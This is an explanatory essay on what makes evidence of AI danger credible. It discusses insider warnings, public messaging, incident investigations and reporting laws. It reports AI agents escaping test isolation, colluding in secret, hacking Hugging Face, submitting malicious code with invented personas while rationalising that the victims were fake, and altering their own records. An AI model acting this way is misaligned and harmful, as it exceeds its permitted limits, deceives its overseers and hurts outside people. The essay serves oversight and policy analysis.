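Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. He left two months before his shares would have vested and shortly before the company went public. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and those shares would presumably lose value if governments took his warning seriously. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*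 reported that he was leaving the industry.

Coxon's claim was about what his colleagues believed, which he was well placed to know. He did not say that the companies' safety work was fake, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. Three Anthropic researchers supported him while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, though Coxon's period was shorter, ending in 2030.

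These statements are good evidence of what some senior staff believe but much weaker evidence that they are right, because people who work together and read the same research could share the same mistake. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

The post *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* on *LessWrong*, a forum where people debate AI risk, argues that Coxon's departure was valuable partly because it prompted these statements from his colleagues. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than in public. If the warnings were only marketing, one would expect them to express more fear in public.

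### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, staff at the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text and gives the number of signatures from each company.

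| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals come from LinkedIn and are rough. People who did not sign may never have seen the statement, so the low shares do not show that most staff disagreed.

Signers risked very little. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. By the end of the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some of them may have feared consequences at work, but anonymity also removed most of the risk of signing.

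The wording also made the letter easier to sign. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks it was the right choice, because fewer senior people would have signed a blunter statement. So the letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but it doesn't show how dangerous they think AI is or what they would give up to make it safer.

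### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. He also repeated that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

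Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued, and adds that the model behind the estimate probably underestimates the effect slightly.

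Amodei and the forecasters could both be right, because he was describing what Anthropic might lose to its competitors and they were estimating how much time the world would gain. Whether a signal is costly depends on the loss to Anthropic, and a six-week delay could be expensive for the company even if it did almost nothing for safety.

But outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One reader on *LessWrong* suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone at the company would expose a fake delay. That seems likely if the delay was an outright lie, but less likely if Anthropic had presented a convenient gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. Better protection against theft also has commercial value.

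Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland's group expects this to do more than the training delay. If Anthropic kept it up, it could postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but he has not adopted such a wait unilaterally. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that 14 days for each of six generations of models would gain less than three months.

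The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic will risk by itself. A conditional pause would be a more convincing signal because the company would risk more. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how a company could stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume that research if competitors did not also pause. A company that did not believe its own warnings would have little reason to take that risk.

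### Why did Coxon's warning spread so far?

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares how many people saw three similar resignation posts on X.

| Who resigned | When | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in the first 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

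Coxon was the most junior of the people Lichtenberg discusses, and his argument was not obviously new. The public's turn against the industry may explain the attention he received, but Sharma's case is evidence against this. Opposition to new data centres became a majority view in the United States in early 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, yet attracted fewer views than Leike had when hardly anyone objected to data centres.

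Lichtenberg also suggests a cascade, in which people take a claim more seriously because they keep seeing it or others seem to believe it. A cascade can start by chance and spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Coxon's colleagues also backed him publicly, and the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed politicians.

Nobody has tested any of these explanations on the posts. Polls have measured opposition to data centres, and economists have studied cascades in general, but their findings don't show why this post spread. Three posts are too few to tell the possible causes apart.

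The view counts also do not measure how many people believed Coxon, because X counts a view even when someone scrolls past a post, laughs at it or shares it to mock the author. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had passed 150 million views and described the public as unsettled, anxious and unsure what to do next. Some politicians responded. Within about two days, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who strongly favours beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. His reaction is better evidence of persuasion than the view count, because it was in tension with his earlier position.

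### Have AI researchers cried wolf?

The computer scientist Cal Newport was unimpressed by Coxon's resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from AI that would improve itself out of control. That did not happen. Such failures are a reasonable mark against other insiders who say the danger is close, but one person's bad forecast is weak evidence that Hubinger's is wrong.

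Many supposed false alarms were proposals for precautions rather than forecasts. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause and gave no date for a disaster. Amodei now calls it premature, because he thinks the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger by studying them. A precaution can be unnecessary without any prediction having failed, but people who keep proposing strict rules for models that turn out to be harmless will lose some credibility.

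Vague warnings are also hard to prove wrong, so nobody can build a track record by making them. Even Hubinger's fairly specific estimate is difficult to test. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the risk of catastrophe over the next decade is 10% or zero. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the listener's confidence in the 10% risk only from 50% to about 47%, because that outcome was 90% likely even if the risk was real.

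### The "Lemoine effect"

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, names a broader pattern after him. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved and the concern is serious, people are used to dismissing it.

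The website's main example is consciousness. In fiction, a machine's claim to have feelings is a turning point. When real chatbots began to make that claim, their developers instructed them not to make confident claims about consciousness. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that people once expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape, but the first cases met with "a collective shrug".

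The events at OpenAI in June 2026 fit this pattern, since staff there seem to have grown used to agents getting around their restrictions. But the public reaction does not fit it well. Coxon's post was at least the fifth prominent resignation or group warning since 2023, yet it attracted far more attention than the earlier ones. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed lawmakers who had presumably heard about milder incidents.

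So the claim that this happens to all alarms about AI is too strong. Repetition may even have the opposite effect by making a strange idea familiar enough for politicians to discuss. A weaker version could still be true, since false tornado alarms seem to reduce trust without destroying it. Researchers could test this by showing some people a series of minor AI incidents and others none, then comparing how both groups react to a serious one.

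### Do warnings of extinction persuade the public?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and human extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

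The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike any they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. Respondents had to choose between messages, so someone who believed all four still had to call one the least compelling. The results therefore measure which messages people preferred, not whether they thought extinction was likely. Nobody checked whether respondents later signed a petition or contacted a politician.

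Trippenbach and colleagues are also advocates who want to build public support for regulating AI. They say so openly and used a standard method, but they were looking for messages that would move people to act. A message can do that without being accurate, as did the story about the Kuwaiti incubators, which Hill & Knowlton apparently chose by testing it on focus groups.

They advise talking about jobs and children instead. This may win more support for regulating AI, but people who worry about their jobs will not necessarily support measures to prevent a loss of control over AI. The survey also predates the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, both of which could have changed how people respond to talk of extinction. Repeating the survey with the same 18 messages would show whether they did.

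## What makes evidence of AI danger believable to institutions?

A message that persuades voters may be of little use to regulators, who have to defend their decisions to companies and courts. Which decisions they can defend depends partly on the kind of evidence they have.

### Five kinds of evidence

Arguments and forecasts usually come first. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their whole research process by the end of 2028. Nobody can check this yet, so a senator has to judge the reasoning and the forecaster. The table ranks five kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest to dismiss.

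| Kind of evidence | Example | Common reason for dismissing it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument or forecast | Kokotajlo's testimony | It is a guess about the future. |
| Laboratory demonstration | In 2025, Anthropic researchers put models in a fictional company, where many of them blackmailed an executive. | The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options. |
| Staged test | British government researchers gave eight models simulated hacking challenges and counted attacks on outsiders. | The models may have known that nothing was real. |
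| Near miss | A model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. | Nobody was hurt, and the conditions were unusual. |
| Actual harm | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. | The damage was limited, and the company has fixed the fault. |

Critics who call demonstrations of AI danger contrived are partly right. A scenario built to produce blackmail may produce it even if the model would never blackmail a customer's staff, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that a model could never blackmail anyone.

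Waiting for actual harm avoids this complaint, but that harm may be what the official wanted to prevent. Near misses are especially valuable because they involve real targets and do little damage. But they are easy to hide, and people can always attribute them to unusual conditions.

### What replaying an incident can establish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a near miss in July 2026 during a hacking exercise it ran with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to its *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

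During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had made them up. It might have made an honest mistake, or it might have attacked anyway. The record of a single run can't separate these explanations, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the event:

1. They took a summary of the model's progress from just before it submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks rely on such summaries because they cannot keep their whole history in view.
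2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary, while another program without internet access invented realistic responses to its actions.
4. They separately asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

With about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs, so the facts about the victim made no visible difference to what it did. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs, a large drop but still too many for a tester to safely rely on the instruction.

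This is strong evidence against an honest mistake, and the reasons Mythos 5 gave are further evidence. It often argued that the maintainer must be fake because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files in their projects too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all 15 supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning.

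The replay can't show how often agents would attack strangers in ordinary work, because every run involved hacking challenges. It also can't show how training produced the behaviour, which only someone with Anthropic's training records could investigate. And much of the evidence about the model's reasoning is text the model itself wrote.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a larger staged test, with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. These rates may be too high or too low. A model may behave worse than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are fake, and GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. Suspecting that its conduct is being tested may instead make a model behave better. Anthropic's newer models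 rarely or never attacked, but they also suspected such a test much more often, so nobody can tell how much their conduct has improved.

The original incident weakens one of these excuses, that the model believed it was playing a game. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real people, so such a belief doesn't make a model's targets any safer.

AISI was investigating its own incident and might have preferred to blame the model, but in August it published its own errors: it had left the internet connection open, had no live monitoring and had set some of the tasks up wrongly. Anthropic might have preferred to blame the test, but its paper *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a matching count. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, and the tenth out-of-bounds run was an OpenAI model's. The two teams shared transcripts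 and findings, so this is not independent confirmation, but it does mean that organizations with different interests accept the same basic facts.

### How much evidence should policy require?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long. Researchers disagree about how policymakers should handle it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure. AI companies also control much of the evidence, and in the past tobacco and oil companies called for more research to delay regulation. The paper argues that the first AI rules should produce evidence. Its 15 goals include model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

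In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors put more weight on basing policy on scientific understanding rather than hype. But they too want policy to generate evidence, for example through testing before release, more openness about safety practices and legal protection for outside researchers.

The two groups therefore agree on many of the next steps. They differ more in how they treat a danger with little evidence so far. Casper and his co-authors think weak rules may be causing the lack of evidence.

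One weakness of their historical argument is that they chose tobacco and fossil fuels knowing that the harm was real. A list of dangers that regulators took seriously but that turned out not to exist might suggest a higher standard of proof. But their practical proposal does not depend on the history. A reporting rule costs little and a legislature can repeal it, so it can be justified at a much lower probability of danger than banning a model.

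The Hugging Face attack also supports their view that companies control the evidence. In June 2026, an official looking for a public case of agents secretly working together would have found nothing like what OpenAI's staff had already seen on their own network.

### Three investigators and six days

The METR and Redwood Research investigation is the best outside evidence about the attack, but OpenAI set its limits. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company to investigate seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI asked for one of them, whether the nature of the test had contributed. The question was fair, but its answer might make the attack look like the product of an odd test.

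The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators kept the right to describe these terms and to say whether a removal mattered. They marked one passage, about how the main model was trained and used, and said OpenAI had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

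The investigators had planned two days on site. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in. They got 1,196 transcripts on the third visit, from a search for any agent that had used the main message board. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as writing that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during that visit. If they had finished on schedule, the same respected investigators would have published a less accurate account.

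They tested whether the later data was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and checking whether the transcripts included the agents that sent them. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This was a good check on missing transcripts, though the copy of the message board also came from OpenAI.

The transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, too much for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

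Hugging Face's own server records confirm the break-in, and the investigators quote many messages directly. Their account of what the agents were trying to achieve is less certain because it relies partly on the model's summaries of very long reasoning.

Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw. This is a good reason not to treat the report as a judgement on OpenAI, but it does little to justify rejecting the report's findings. An official can accept the findings about the agents without drawing conclusions about the questions OpenAI excluded. Madoff's investors wrongly treated an SEC examination for one kind of misconduct as evidence that he was honest in general.

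### What an independent inquiry would need

METR published a proposal for such inquiries the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the proposal would have companies log incidents systematically and independent researchers lead the investigations of the most serious ones, or at least review them in depth. The table compares the access METR wanted with the access the investigators got.

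| METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model. |
| Complete transcripts | They had about 1,300, most with small gaps. |
| Interviews with staff | They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | The agreement excluded questions about training. |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | They had six days. |

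METR also suggests that the deepest inquiries retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be slow and probably expensive, so METR accepts that a narrower inquiry could publish the basic facts first.

Preparing material for outsiders can reveal incidents that an internal search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, staff found an overlooked set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

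Fortune (2026) cites Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, as saying that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents. It is independent of the airlines and the agency that regulates them, and it can demand evidence. Manufacturers take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the conclusions. Its job is to find causes rather than assign blame, and courts cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

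Much of this could carry over to AI, but investigators would face some new difficulties. People outside the developer may not know that an AI incident has happened, whereas a plane crash is public. Some of OpenAI's agents also tried to alter their own records, which an aircraft can't do to its flight recorder. But investigators can rerun a model many times, as AISI did, which isn't possible with a crash.

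Separating causes from blame may also be harder for AI incidents than for aviation accidents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a legal group sued OpenAI over the attack on 29 September. At the hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley suggested that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but it also increases the financial risk of being candid about them. Aviation partly avoids this conflict by keeping the accident investigation board's conclusions out of court.

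Congress can demand evidence too, but it moves slowly. Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP, and he said its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. Painter (2026) told the senators in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had actually observed from AI systems. The senators still disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead, and a better inquiry into the attack would not have settled that dispute about the remedy.

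### Can thresholds agreed in advance replace belief?

A company can decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger, so that nobody has to win an argument about a strange claim during a crisis.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets such levels. A model is at the "critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI committed to having safeguards for such a model during development, not just before release.

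People can agree on what happened at Hugging Face and still dispute whether the models had reached this level. Without being asked, the agents found an unknown flaw in the software around their test, got onto the internet and broke into another company. That looks close to the second definition. But the agents also used working Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online, and hundreds of them worked together. Hugging Face is also one company, not "many" critical systems, and people could argue for a long time about whether it was well protected.

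A threshold like this moves the argument from whether a model is dangerous to whether it fits the definition. The company that would have to stop work makes that judgement and can revise the framework.

Thresholds based on events are easier to apply. A company could require staff to stop a test whenever an isolated agent reaches the internet or contacts another agent, until someone can explain how it did so. This rule would have applied at OpenAI in late May and again on 27 June, without anyone having to imagine an attack on another company. METR already scores incidents for overreach and deception, so a company could also agree to an outside review of any incident that scores high on both. Such rules would stop some harmless tests, so they would still depend on executives taking the danger seriously enough to accept those stops in advance.

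### What the law requires

Europe, California and New York have laws on reporting AI incidents. All three mainly cover the developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. | The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the Act since August 2026. |
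| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | It protects staff whose work concerns serious safety risks, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | It has no section like California's. |

These deadlines would probably not have made the Hugging Face attack public any sooner. They start when a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI went public soon after it realized that its models were responsible. The harder problem was the seven weeks or so before that, because staff had seen an agent using the message board in late May but did not grasp what it meant.

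California's law probably would not have required a report in June. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the law mostly covers incidents that injure or kill people. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) identifies serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk as a challenge for US lawmakers.

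The whistleblower section has a similar gap. It protects an employee who warns the authorities about a danger only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who had only seen agents leaving one another notes could hardly claim to believe that, even though the notes were a good reason to investigate. The section therefore offers less protection to employees whose evidence justifies an investigation but not yet an alarming conclusion.

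There is no equivalent federal law. Congress has not enacted either of two proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and any bill it does not pass by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), Rep. Lieu's office used the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to argue for a way to shut models down. In the autumn, IAPP thought any AI safety law might have only a remote chance of passing before the November elections.

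### Forged evidence

Almost all the evidence about an AI incident is digital text, which is easy to fake. A tipster could invent a transcript, as Curveball invented mobile laboratories. The AI system under investigation could also forge the record, as some of OpenAI's agents did in small experiments.

Forgery also helps people deny real evidence. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a wrongdoer can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend."

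In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians could regain support by calling stories about real scandals false. These denials won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but did little when they had watched it on video.

These results may not carry over to AI companies, and video has become much easier to fake since. They are still a reason for concern, because a leaked transcript is text. OpenAI could not easily have benefited from calling real evidence fake in July, because Hugging Face had its own records. A company could do so much more easily if the only evidence were a file copied by a single whistleblower.

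The best protection against forged evidence is to get the same facts from someone who could not have coordinated the forgery. A company that hosts the developer's computers could confirm, without seeing the transcript, when an agent went online. Developers can also send logs to a system that neither the agents nor the staff running the test can edit. In October 2026 METR argued that tools for observing AI systems should count as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

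### One tip, from intake to decision

Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that AI agents in a company's hacking tests are secretly reaching the internet, and that managers plan to continue the tests. The regulator can demand records and stop a test. The figures in this example are illustrative.

An official records an engineer's tip on the day it arrives, asks for the name and dates of the test, and notes how the engineer knows. Of the last 1,000 similar tips, 20 were true, so the official starts by giving this one a 2% chance of being true. The engineer sounds sincere, but the official does not yet need to decide whether to believe the story.

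The official asks the company's internet provider for records of traffic from the test machines. These records can test the tip, just as the clearing house's records could have tested Madoff's claimed trades. The check costs $20,000. It detects 90% of true cases but also flags 5% of false ones, because some unexpected traffic turns out to be authorized. Among 1,000 tips, it would flag 18 true ones and 49 false ones. The records show unexplained traffic, so the chance that this tip is true rises to 27%.

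**Outside review.** The company suspends the test for two weeks while three independent investigators examine its logs. This costs $2.3 million, mostly because of the delay. Such reviews confirm 95% of the true cases they examine and 2% of the false ones. The investigators find that agents had got around the block, which raises the probability to about 95%.

The regulator orders the company not to resume the test until it has repaired the isolation and an outsider has tried to break it. The order costs the company $20 million, which is clearly worthwhile if a real breakout would cause $100 million of avoidable damage on average.

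| Response to 1,000 such tips | Cost | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | Nothing | Nothing |
| Check, review, then decide | $536 million | $1.71 billion |
| Order every test to stop at once | $20 billion | $2 billion |

False alarms account for about $152 million of the staged process's cost, or roughly $155,000 for each false tip. Most of that comes from the 49 reviews that find nothing, not from the checks, so a more accurate check would save more money than a cheaper one. The whole process is worthwhile if the average avoidable damage exceeds about $31 million.

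The calculation leaves out some losses. Nearly three-quarters of the reviews would find no danger, and companies would cite them as proof that the regulator panics. The regulator could limit this by publishing beforehand what share of reviews it expects to find no danger, and by reporting the result of every review. A company might also work out which engineer sent a tip, so engineers who report in good faith need protection whatever the review finds.

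If the provider's records had shown no unexplained traffic, the chance that the tip was true would have fallen to about 0.2%. The official would have closed the case but kept the tip on file. If a second engineer, who had not spoken to the first, had later reported the same thing, the official would have had reason to check again with different records.
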